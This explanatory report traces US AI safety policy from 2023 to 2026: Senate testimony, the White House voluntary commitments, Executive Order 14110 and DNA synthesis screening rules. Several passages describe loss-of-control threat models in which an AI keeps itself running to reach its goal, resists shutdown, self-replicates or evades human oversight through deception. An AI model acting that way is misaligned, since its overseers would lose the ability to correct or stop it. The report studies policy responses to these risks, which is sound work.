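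Amodei came close to expressing this worry in one passage. He warned that AI was so hard to control, even for developers who made safety a priority, that rigorous standards might slow its development substantially, and that this "may be a necessary outcome". He based this argument on the difficulty of control rather than on biological risk.

### Bengio and Russell on control

Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal and a Turing Award winner, gave loss of control much more weight. In the summary of his *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he wrote that no current advanced AI system was "demonstrably safe against the risk of loss of control to a misaligned AI". The summary does not mention biological weapons, except perhaps as part of "major threats to democracy and national security".

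In the main text of his testimony, Bengio described three ways that AI might cause major harm. The first was deliberate misuse, including the design of biological and chemical weapons and computer viruses. The second was accidents with AI used as a tool, such as biased loan decisions or bad advice to military commanders during a nuclear crisis. The third was loss of control, which his summary had put first.

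Bengio thought misuse was already possible with existing systems. As evidence, he cited the MIT classroom exercise, writing that non-experts had coaxed GPT-4 into advising them on how to "design pandemic-grade pathogens". This overstated the result, because the viruses the chatbots named were already known.

Bengio's account of loss of control relied on reasoning rather than experiments. Like OpenAI, he argued that a system might try to keep running because that would help it reach its goal. He compared the underlying problem, specifying a goal for an AI system, to writing a contract. A company that hires a contractor cannot list every circumstance in advance, so the contractor can follow the letter of the agreement and still defeat its purpose. Bengio wrote that nobody had solved this problem for AI systems.

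He also argued against waiting, because people tend to close loopholes only after someone has exploited them, and with a sufficiently powerful system the first failure might be irreparable. This is the main objection to learning about control indirectly. Amodei's plan works best if early failures are small enough to learn from, but Bengio feared there might be only a few chances to get alignment right.

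Bengio described an extreme future case of misuse in which an autonomous AI system might order DNA from biotechnology companies and hire people who did not realise they were helping to assemble a lethal pathogen. Much the same thing could happen with a system that was no longer under human control, so checks on DNA orders would be useful against a rogue system as well as a terrorist.

Bengio did not mention biological weapons in his spoken statement. He told senators about discrimination, disinformation, and the "even more concerning" prospect of losing control of superhuman AI. He asked for licences, independent audits, research on defences against "rogue AIs", and safety spending at least equal to the world's investment in making AI more capable.

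Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, spoke last. He explained in his written statement that his research over the previous decade had focused on "the problem of control" (Russell, 2023, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*). He described this as the question of how people could keep power, forever, over entities more powerful than themselves.

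At the hearing, Russell recalled that the computing pioneer Alan Turing had warned in 1951 that machines would eventually take control. He said the world had responded as if it had received an email from approaching aliens and replied, "Humanity is currently out of the office." Russell traced the danger to badly specified objectives. He said that social media programs trained to get more clicks had learned to manipulate their users, and that with large language models nobody knew what the objectives were.

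To address loss of control, Russell proposed a compulsory "kill switch" for any system that breaks into other computers or replicates itself. He also proposed banning algorithms that can decide to kill people, especially if they are connected to nuclear weapons. Biological weapons came up at the end of his list, where he said companies should have to withdraw products for behaviour ranging from defaming real people to "helping terrorists build biological weapons".

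Amodei reported on six months of testing by specialists and estimated when the danger would arrive. His evidence had serious gaps, but senators could ask for the results. Neither professor had a comparable study, and they instead offered a theory of why capable systems might become uncontrollable, with some early examples.

### What senators and reporters took up

Blumenthal had read the statements in advance, and he combined the two dangers in his opening remarks. He said the "science fiction image" that held people's attention was of an out-of-control AI device copying itself and perhaps creating pandemic viruses, by human design or by mistake. He called for research into defences against AI that resists being turned off. He also said that "a number" of the witnesses had put the most severe biological dangers two years away, and that it might be less, though Amodei had written two to three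 years.

Blumenthal's list of possible rules for AI included licences for high-risk development, independent testing, transparency, and limits on the use of AI in elections and nuclear warfare, but no specific limit on biological uses. The testing might well have covered biology, but he did not say so.

The senators began with more familiar topics. Blumenthal asked all three witnesses about immediate threats to the 2024 election, saying that nothing focuses Congress's attention like an election. Hawley then asked who controlled the technology, and Amodei agreed that Google had invested about $300 million in Anthropic for a stake of at least 10 percent. Hawley feared a world in which a few corporations controlled AI and became "governments unto themselves".

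News organisations were quicker to pick up the warnings about weapons. The Washington Times (2023) opened its report that day with the spread of bioweapons to irresponsible people, and treated existential risk as Amodei's longer-term concern. Fox News also led with biological attacks, but quoted his caveat that the models filled in the steps incompletely and unreliably. The headline of Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) mentioned only weapons, but its first sentence also included the warning that AI was closer than expected to overtaking human intelligence. All three reports featured Amodei more prominently than Bengio and Russell.

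*Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023), by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, instead praised the senators and witnesses for their "substantive discussion of existential risks from AI". Both descriptions are fair. The biological warning was easier to report because it came with a study, a culprit and a date. But loss of control probably got more speaking time than biological misuse, at least in the opening statements, because two of the three witnesses made it their main concern.

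### The bills and the December forum

Earlier in July, before Amodei testified, Senators Edward Markey, a Democrat, and Ted Budd, a Republican, had introduced two bills on AI and health security. The Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act would have told federal health officials to assess whether people could use AI, deliberately or by accident, to develop new pathogens or biological and chemical weapons. The companion bill called for a strategy to prepare the public health system for threats from AI. Neither bill became law on its own, and neither would have required anything of AI developers.

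Blumenthal and Hawley's own bill from that summer would have denied AI companies the protection from liability that Section 230, a federal law, gives social media platforms for what their users post. At the July hearing, Hawley described it as the first bipartisan Senate bill to put safeguards around AI development. Someone harmed by either kind of danger might in theory have sued under it, though suing would be of little use after a pandemic.

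Senator Ossoff, whose questioning prompted Altman's remark about biological agents, was still working on the subject three years later. In a June 2026 letter, his office asked the White House science office whether it had replaced the government's framework for screening DNA orders (Senator Ossoff's office, 2026).

On 6 December 2023, Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, held a closed forum whose title alluded to loss of control, "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". It was one of a series at which senators heard from company leaders, researchers and campaigners, and it produced no legislation of its own. Biological misuse was on the agenda too, since Casagrande wrote his statement on the Gryphon study for this forum.

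## What did AI companies promise the White House in July 2023?

On 21 July 2023, seven companies made eight promises to the White House about how they would develop AI. One was to test their most powerful future models for a list of dangers. The first item on the list was biological, chemical and radiological weapons, and the fourth was self-replication. Officials kept biological risk but left out self-replication in the shorter texts that most people read.

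### From the May meeting to the July announcement

The promises grew out of a meeting on 4 May between Vice President Kamala Harris, senior officials and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google. Biden dropped by and told the companies to make sure their products were safe before releasing them. The official account of the meeting (White House, 2023) listed risks to safety, security, human and civil rights, privacy, jobs and democratic values, but did not mention biological weapons or loss of control. *Statement by the Vice President After Meeting with CEOs* (Harris, 2023) similarly warned of threats to safety, civil rights, privacy and trust in democracy.

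That day, officials and executives discussed openness about AI systems, ways to evaluate them, and how to protect them from attackers. Companies made promises on all three in July. Officials also urged the companies to follow the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and NIST's risk framework, neither of which mentions biological weapons.

It is clear how cybersecurity got into the July text, because the companies asked for a follow-up meeting on it and the White House held one. It is harder to tell how biology got there. OpenAI had published its weapons tests in March, Anthropic's study with Gryphon was under way, and the visitor with the box of test tubes may already have been to the White House. Any of these could have influenced the drafters, who gave no reason for naming biological risk.

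Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the commitments in July 2023. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists eight more that signed on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple signed in July 2024.

### The eight promises and their scope

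The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. The companies promised to:

1. red-team their models, using both their own staff and outside experts
2. share information about risks with one another and with governments
3. protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and leaks
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws
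5. help users tell whether sound and images are AI-generated
6. publish reports on what their models can do, where they fall short and how people should use them
7. give priority to research on societal risks, such as bias and loss of privacy
8. use advanced AI to help with problems such as cancer and climate change

The companies intended to keep these promises until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. A clause on scope limited any promise that mentioned particular models to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the text gave GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 as examples of that frontier. So a company had not promised to red-team a new model that only matched GPT-4.

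Tim Fist pointed out this gap in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a set of comments by researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He added that the promises seemed to exclude specialised systems without GPT-4's breadth. His colleague Caleb Withers's examples of why AI might threaten biosecurity included AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and the drug-discovery program that had suggested nerve agents. Both are specialised systems, so the promise to test for biological risks probably would not have covered similar systems.

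Officials changed which models the promises covered for the companies that signed in September. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) applied the promises to any generative model more powerful than the same company's best existing one, even if it was well behind GPT-4. It also loosened the testing promise by requiring companies to consider each danger only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". This was sensible for a company like Adobe, whose main AI product makes images, but it also let each company decide for itself that a danger was irrelevant.

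### Five dangers to test for

Under the promise on red-teaming, the companies agreed to give "significant attention" to five subjects, in this order:

- **Biological, chemical and radiological risks**, such as the ways an AI system could make it easier to develop, design, acquire or use a weapon.
- **Cyber capabilities**, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The text adds that these abilities can also be useful for defence, so a company might reasonably leave them in.
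- **System interaction and tool use**, meaning what a model can do when people connect it to other software or equipment, including whether it can control physical systems.
- **Self-replication**, for which the text gives no examples.
- **Societal risks**, such as bias and discrimination.

OpenAI had already covered several of these subjects in its GPT-4 system card, so for OpenAI, much of the list was a promise to continue what it was already doing.

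The usual grouping is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN), but the drafters left out nuclear weapons and did not explain why. They may have thought that AI models would help less with nuclear weapons, which require scarce material and large facilities, or they may have been careless. The omission is easy to miss. Even the researchers who later scored the companies summarised this part of the list as covering nuclear threats, although they quoted it correctly in an appendix.

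Self-replication is the item closest to loss of control, but it is only one ability that an uncontrolled system might use. The companies did not promise to test whether a model would deceive its developers or resist being shut down. In the same passage, they promised to support research on interpretability, the study of how AI systems reach their decisions, which might eventually help developers detect a hidden aim.

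### What officials kept when they shortened the list

The White House described the dangers in four places: the detailed list, the introduction to the same document, the one-sentence heading for the red-teaming promise, and a separate fact sheet. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the fact sheet in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

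| Danger | Place in the detailed list | Words in the detailed list | In the introduction? | In the heading? | In the fact sheet's sentence on testing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological (with chemical and radiological) | 1 | 24 | Yes, biological only | Yes, biological only | Yes, biological only |
| Cyber | 2 | 38 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tool use | 3 | 15 | No | No | No |
| Self-replication | 4 | 11 | No | No | No |
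| Societal | 5 | 7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Biological risk is listed first, but this is only weak evidence that it had priority, because both "biological, cybersecurity, and societal risks" in the introduction and "biosecurity and cybersecurity" in the fact sheet are in alphabetical order. The better evidence is that officials kept biology every time they gave only two or three examples, while they dropped chemical and radiological weapons and self-replication. They also kept societal risks every time, even though these came last in the detailed list, so a low place in that list does not explain why they dropped self-replication.

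In the detailed list, the entry covering biological risk and two other kinds of weapon runs to 24 words, longer than the entry on self-replication. The entry on cyber risk is the longest because it includes the remark about defence. Across the whole document, societal risks get much more space than either biological risk or self-replication, because a separate promise covers research on them.

The detailed list contains no forecasts and treats all five subjects as things to investigate, so the hedging differs little between them. The fact sheet made a stronger claim, describing biosecurity and cybersecurity as examples of "some of the most significant sources of AI risks". Other accounts soon dropped the words "some of". The law firm WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023) quoted the phrase without them, and the news report carried in PBS's *White House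 sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* shortened it to "major risks, such as to biosecurity and cybersecurity". Neither passage mentions that the companies had also promised to test for self-replication.

The companies promised to give both dangers the same "significant attention", with no office, budget or penalty attached to either. Fist wanted a way for companies to prove that they had kept their promises. His colleague Paul Scharre saw a "gaping hole" in the fact sheet's statement that companies would release model weights only when they intended to and had considered the security risks. Once a company publishes a model's weights, other people can remove the safeguards. Scharre noted that an uncensored version of one of Meta's Llama 2 models had appeared online within a day of the model's release. A company could therefore test a model for biological risks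 and train it to refuse dangerous questions, then publish it in a form that anyone could alter.

### Did the companies keep their promises?

Miller (2024), in *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?*, reported that the companies said they were working to keep their promises. Outsiders found the results uneven, and testing for self-replication was one of the weak points. A year after the announcement, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported, citing Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies' safety work, that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for self-replication. A Meta spokesperson confirmed that the company did not test for it specifically, but said that it did assess whether its models could carry out cyber operations on their own, which might be a step towards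 self-replication.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed check of whether the companies kept their promises. They turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each of the 480 cases separately. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

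The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which had signed a year later than most of the others, scored 13%. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%.

These figures measure disclosure more than conduct. A company that ran thorough tests in secret would score zero for them, and most of the promises did not require publication. The scores can also be too generous. A company whose main models produced no sound or images automatically received all four points for labelling such material, which is 13% of the total. Wang and colleagues give the average for protecting model weights as 17% in their summary and 23% in their results. The difference matches the effect of similarly giving Palantir full marks because it did not appear to develop frontier models.

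On red-teaming the average was only 35%. One of the three questions on this promise was whether a company's tests covered every danger on the list, and only OpenAI and Anthropic passed. That question was all or nothing, so a company that had tested for four dangers scored the same as one that had tested for none. The researchers' notes on individual companies are more informative. For the seven original signatories, they record the following:

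| Company and model | Tests for CBRN risks | Tests for self-replication |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Reported | Reported |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Reported | Reported |
| Google, Gemini 1.0 | Reported | Unclear; the notes fault only its coverage of tool use |
| Amazon, Nova | Reported | No evidence found |
| Meta, Llama 3.3 | Reported | No evidence found |
| Microsoft, Phi-4 | No results in the model's technical report | Not included in its testing framework |
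| Inflection, Inflection 3.0 | Some, which the company said it was expanding | Unclear |

These companies reported more fully on weapons testing than on testing for self-replication. At least five of the seven had published something about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) tests, while only two had clearly done so for self-replication. However, the notes rarely separate biological tests from the other three kinds, and they count a company even if it only briefly stated that it had run an evaluation. Grant Fergusson of EPIC told Transformer that "we don't actually know the results of their red teaming".

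Companies could also defend some of the gaps, because Wang and colleagues scored each company's main model whether or not it was powerful enough to fall under the July scope clause. Amazon, Meta or Microsoft might have argued that a test for self-replication was worth running only on a more capable model. But that argument would mean the companies had in effect ranked the two dangers themselves, although the White House had asked for significant attention to both.

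The study could not show whether the promises changed anything. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with full coverage, were already working with outsiders to test for dangerous abilities before they signed.

Companies have since paid more attention to risks related to control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that most developers' safety frameworks, which explain how they will manage severe risks, concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyber capabilities and autonomous behaviour. In 2025, several developers added sections on misalignment and on models that can copy themselves and adapt.

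Written plans may still give inadequate protection. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published grades from seven outside reviewers for nine AI companies, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). As a group, the companies scored lowest on existential safety, which includes preventing a capable system from escaping human control. Several reviewers, including Stuart Russell, were already known for their concern about advanced AI, and the grades did not cover the White House promises. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their models reached certain danger levels. None of them had promised the White House such a pause in 2023.

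## What did Executive Order 14110 require, and what became of it?

Three months after the voluntary commitments, President Biden made some of them compulsory. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which he signed on 30 October, required companies building the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. It also gave federal agencies a series of tasks on AI and biological weapons. It mentioned loss of control only twice, briefly, and gave no agency a task devoted to it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but his administration later brought back one of its main biological measures, the screening of DNA orders, in a stricter form.

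An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It can use powers that Congress has already granted but cannot create new ones, and the next president can cancel it.

### The dangers in the definition

Many of the order's safety measures concern "dual-use foundation models". To count as one, a model had to have learned from broad data, contain at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and be useful across a wide range of subjects. It also had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it would. The drafters gave three examples of such tasks, in this order:

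1. making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, produce, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons
2. enabling powerful cyber attacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically
3. permitting "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or ..."

In the order's text, the first two examples are 21 words each and the third is 14. They have the same legal weight, since any one of them was enough for a model to qualify. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards, since other people might remove them.

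The third example is narrower than the loss of control that Bengio and Russell had described to senators. It appears in a list of tasks at which a model might perform well, so the drafters were treating evasion as an ability, like finding software flaws. They did not address whether a model would try it without instructions. The wording also leaves it unclear whether the model or its user does the evading.

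### What companies had to report

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act to make companies report. The law gives presidents some power over private industry for national defence. He gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start collecting information on what models a company was training or planned to train, who held the weights and how they protected them, and how the models had performed in red-team tests.

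NIST had 270 days to write guidance for those tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had already run on four subjects, listed in this order: making it easier for "non-state actors", such as terrorist groups, to develop, acquire and use biological weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws; using software or tools to influence real or virtual events; and "the possibility for self ...".

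These are the first four subjects of the July commitments, in the same order. Officials had dropped the fifth, societal risks such as bias. The drafters seem to have reused the July list, so biology's first place is only weak new evidence that they gave it priority. But they did narrow the first item from biological, chemical and radiological risks to biological weapons alone.

The interim rule required companies to report tests but not to run them, so a company that had never tested a model for self-replication had nothing to report. This gap mattered more for self-replication than for weapons because fewer companies were testing for it, as the later check of the voluntary commitments found. The interim list also left out deception, although the definition mentions it.

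The order's reporting requirement applied to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, and the threshold was far lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

### Section 4.4 and the biological tasks

Biological weapons were the main subject of section 4.4, which takes up more than two of the order's 39 pages. The section's title refers to all CBRN threats, but its first sentence calls for "a particular focus on biological weapons". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote soon afterwards that readers might be surprised to find rules about DNA in an order on AI. It concluded that the White House considered biological risk a major concern for AI safety.

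Half of the section was about finding out how serious the danger was. The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to assess how people might misuse AI to develop or produce CBRN weapons, and how AI might help counter them. It had to consult AI companies, academics, outside testers and the Energy Department. In a report to the president, it then had to identify which types of model were dangerous and recommend how to regulate their training, release and use.

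The Defense Department, meanwhile, had 120 days to hire the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the government on science, for a study of AI and biosecurity. The study was to cover:

- how AI could increase biological risks, including through generative models trained on biological data
- whether the government's own data on pathogens could make such models more dangerous
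- how AI could reduce biological risks

With these two studies, the order covered both biological risks officials had been warned about, chatbots that might guide a beginner and software that might help design new pathogens. CSET, which called such software biological design tools, wanted to know how the experts would measure the risk with and without AI, because existing rules on dangerous research did not adequately define what level of risk was worrying.

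The other half of section 4.4 dealt with nucleic acid synthesis screening. Laboratories routinely order custom-made DNA and RNA from specialist companies, which send it by post. A company that screens its orders compares each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and checks who the customer is. A match may lead to questions, a refusal or a report to the authorities. Biden's order set out four steps:

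1. Within 180 days, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) would publish a framework for screening, including ways to identify dangerous sequences, check customers and report suspicious orders.
2. In the same period, NIST would begin working with the industry on technical standards and on keeping databases of dangerous sequences secure.
3. Within 180 days of the framework's publication, agencies that fund life-sciences research would require their grant holders to buy only from suppliers that followed it. A supplier could qualify simply by declaring that it did.
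4. Homeland Security would develop ways to stress-test the screening, and then report on the results every year.

CSET pointed out that the first two steps would happen at the same time, so it was unclear how the industry's advice would reach the people writing the framework.

The third step was the most important because it turned the government's voluntary screening guidance into a condition of funding. Biosecurity experts had been recommending a compulsory system for many years. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), a policy history published by RAND, traces the guidance back to 2010. Officials had revised it in 2023, so the order could use an existing remedy for biological misuse, which would have been useful even without chatbots.

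The rule also applied only through federal funding, so CSET expected it to reach most biological research but not a lone attacker without a federal grant. Screening against a list of dangerous sequences can fail if a capable person alters a sequence enough that it no longer matches, and AI could make such alterations easier.

Outside section 4.4, Biden told the Energy Department to develop tools for testing whether AI models could produce dangerous outputs. At a minimum, the tools had to cover nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical infrastructure and energy-security threats. Nuclear threats came first in this list but were missing from the July commitments. The department had 270 days to plan the work and, as far as funding allowed, begin it. The tools also had to assess "near-term extrapolations" of what AI could do, which was consistent with warnings from Anthropic and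 Gryphon that the next models mattered more than the current ones.

### Did loss of control get anything of its own?

A reading of the whole order turns up no task, office or report devoted to loss of control. The order mentions the subject directly only twice, in its definition of dual-use foundation models and in its reporting rule, and the two mentions total 20 words.

| Part of the order | Biological misuse | Loss of control |
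|---|---|---|
| "Most pressing security risks" in the opening principles | Biotechnology comes first | Not mentioned |
| Definition of a dual-use foundation model | First example, as part of CBRN | Third example |
| Test results to report until NIST wrote guidance | First | Fourth and last, as self-replication |
| NIST benchmarks for harmful abilities | Biosecurity is an example | Not mentioned |
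| Energy Department testing tools | Included | Not mentioned |
| Security reviews of government data | Included, as part of CBRN | Not mentioned |
| Special studies | Homeland Security and the National Academies | None |
| Safeguards outside AI companies | DNA screening | None |
| Regular reports | Annual report on tests of DNA screening | None |
| New office or dedicated budget | None | None |

The table somewhat understates what the order could have done about loss of control. The White House defined red-teaming to include the search for "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors", which would cover a model that resists shutdown. If NIST had included tests for deception in its guidance, companies that ran them would have had to report the results. The general system of testing and reporting could therefore have addressed loss of control, but only if NIST chose to include it, whereas the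 order left agencies much less discretion over biology.

Biological misuse was one of many subjects in the order, which also dealt with civil rights, workers, privacy, immigration and the government's own use of AI, often at greater length. Among the security risks, cyber attacks received comparable attention. The order called for trials of AI that could find flaws in government software, and for rules requiring cloud computing companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that might be useful in cyber attacks. It created clearly more duties related to biology than to loss of control, but not clearly more than to cyber attacks.

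### The studies and the revocation

Homeland Security delivered its assessment in April 2024 and published it in June. The National Academies study took longer because the order set a deadline for signing the contract but none for finishing the work. It appeared in March 2025, after Biden had left office and the order had been revoked.

The National Academies concluded that AI tools could design simple biological structures such as toxins, but could not yet design a new virus. In August 2026, however, Science published work that used AI to engineer new viruses, according to *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*, a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. Those viruses infect bacteria rather than people, so they are not evidence that AI can design a human pathogen.

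Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. This ended the order's instruction to collect AI companies' results from tests for self-replication and biological weapons. The order had also called for the screening framework, but the framework was a separate document that nobody had yet withdrawn.

### DNA screening from 2024 to 2026

OSTP had published the framework on 29 April 2024, the first working day after its deadline. The announcement, White House OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), presented the framework as a way to manage AI's risks while keeping its benefits for synthetic biology. According to the online summary *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening*, to qualify, suppliers had to declare that they screened sequences and customers, reported suspicious orders to the FBI, kept records and met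 some basic information security rules. CSET had asked whether the framework would also cover benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in a customer's own laboratory, and it did.

On 5 May 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, on the safety and security of biological research, which gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework. ASPR, the government's preparedness agency, posted a notice of this on its page about the old rules, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The RAND-published history describes the new order as countermanding the earlier requirements and leaving the future of screening uncertain.

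Some specialists used the delay to argue for a stronger system. In June 2025, *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292* (Mackelprang, 2025) set out recommendations from EBRC, an American engineering biology group. Under these, grant holders would buy only from suppliers whose screening had passed an outside assessment, starting in January 2026. This would have been a substantial change, because the old framework had relied mainly on suppliers' own declarations.

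The 90-day deadline passed in August 2025 without a replacement. Senator Ossoff's office wrote to the White House in June 2026, more than 400 days after Trump's order. The senator asked whether OSTP needed new powers from Congress and whether the use of AI in biology should itself be regulated.

That month, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory. The think tank FAI, one of the organisers, published it as *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Other signatories included Nobel laureates, national security experts and leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA. Industries rarely ask for laws that would bind them, but the DNA companies had a commercial reason as well as a safety one, since a company that pays for careful screening is at a disadvantage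 against a competitor that does not.

The AI companies' position was also convenient for them, since the duties of compulsory screening would fall mostly on DNA suppliers. But that isn't an argument against screening, because it works whether an attacker gets information from a chatbot, a textbook or a colleague.

The replacement appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two biosecurity specialists at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, compares it with the old framework. CITI Program's guide for research institutions, *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, adds some detail on how it will work.

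| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers covered | Holders of federal life-sciences funding | The same |
| Evidence that a supplier screens | Mainly the supplier's own declaration | Use of a screening system that NIST has verified, and a place on a public list of approved suppliers |
| Benchtop synthesisers | Rules on their sale | The machine must also refuse any job that a verified system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use |
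| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Screening operators also report them directly to authorities such as the FBI |

Under the new policy, suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA and RNA, and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test the screening systems by trying to get past them. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and a single researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy will take full effect in October 2027.

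Scientists who spoke to the journal *Science* were mostly positive about the policy but saw several ways around it, according to the Chinese summary *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary screening to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt, the MIT biologist behind the classroom exercise and probably the box of test tubes, agreed that the policy would make DNA harder to misuse, but worried that someone could buy many short pieces from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that people can also modify existing DNA without ordering any, and that the rules apply only to new benchtop machines, so those already in laboratories could still be misused.

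The main gap, which CSET identified in 2023, is that a private company or an individual without federal funding can still buy from a supplier that screens nothing. The policy encourages suppliers to screen all their orders, but NTI found no means of enforcing this. Bills in both chambers of Congress would extend the requirement to every supplier. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributed the political momentum for screening partly to rare bipartisan agreement on national security, but also listed congressional gridlock among the obstacles.

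### The Action Plan, the research policy and the missing staff

Before the new screening policy appeared, the Trump administration published two other policies that touched on AI and biology. One was the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which warned that AI could "create new pathways for malicious actors to synthesize harmful pathogens", as quoted in Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*. The plan called for federally funded institutions to use DNA suppliers with strong screening and customer checks, for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers, and for the government to test advanced models for national security risks, including biological ones.

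Trump's advisers therefore kept the core of Biden's biological programme, even though they presented the plan as a break with his approach to AI. They also proposed research on interpretability and AI control, which Biden's order had lacked. This research was partly meant to make AI dependable enough for military use, as well as to respond to warnings about runaway systems.

The July 2026 policy, which also fulfilled part of Executive Order 14292, concerned laboratory research and ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous by enhancing its properties. Federally funded scientists may still use AI to design a new form of a pathogen, unless the work involves an "entity of concern". They may not use the funding to make it if doing so would count as dangerous gain-of-function research. OSTP would convene a group of agencies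 to monitor developments in AI and biology.

Allowing the design but not the laboratory work makes sense if making a pathogen is the hard part. It also protects much useful research, since the same software may help scientists develop vaccines. The weakness is that someone without federal funding could try to make a published design, and might be able to order the DNA from a supplier that does not screen orders.

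Meanwhile, the White House had lost most of its biosecurity specialists. Three former officials told the Washington Post, for the August 2026 report that The Philadelphia Inquirer carried, that up to 30 people worked on biological security there at the end of Biden's term. The number fell rapidly after Trump returned, and at times nobody there worked only on biosecurity. The temporary replacements included a junior fellow without a security clearance and a part-timer from RAND. The White House did not address questions about the staffing changes, but said Biden's screening policy had been inadequate and technically limited despite the number of people working on it.

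The former officials spoke anonymously, and some may have had reasons to defend their old teams, but some of the changes they described are easy to identify. The White House removed all the staff from its pandemic preparedness office. Under Biden's order, that office was supposed to receive the National Academies study and the annual reports on DNA screening. The White House revived the office in spring 2026, as Ebola spread in Africa. The administration also broke up parts of Homeland Security that had dealt with biological threats.

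One former official thought the cuts had left the White House unable to make lasting policy. The November screening policy is some evidence against the most pessimistic version of that view, because it is stricter than the one it replaced. But it will require NIST to do a lot in a short time, and the agency's duties depend on funding, which Endy told Science was uncertain.

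## Why did biological sequence models get a threshold a thousand times lower?

Under Executive Order 14110, a developer's duty to report depended on how much computing went into training a model. Section 4.2(b) set the general threshold at 10²⁶ operations. For models trained on "primarily biological sequence data", meaning mostly DNA, RNA or protein sequences, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Biology was the only danger for which the order set a separate, lower threshold. The most likely reason is that even the largest biological models used far less computing than the largest chatbots, so a single threshold set with chatbots in mind would have missed them all.

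The White House set both numbers as interim thresholds. The Commerce Department was supposed to replace them with its own technical conditions and update those regularly.

### Counting the operations

An operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. Outsiders can estimate it from the number of parameters (N) and the number of units of training data, called tokens (D):

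training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

A token is a short word or part of a longer one in ordinary text, and usually one of the amino acids that make up the protein in a protein sequence. To predict a token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter. The resulting formula, about six operations per parameter per token, suits the design behind most chatbots and many protein models, but it is less reliable for the many biological models with unusual designs.

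Training a protein model with 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²² operations, which is below the biological threshold. Using 100 billion parameters and the same data raises the total to 6 × 10²³. A laboratory would have to report the larger model, even though the general threshold is about 170 times higher.

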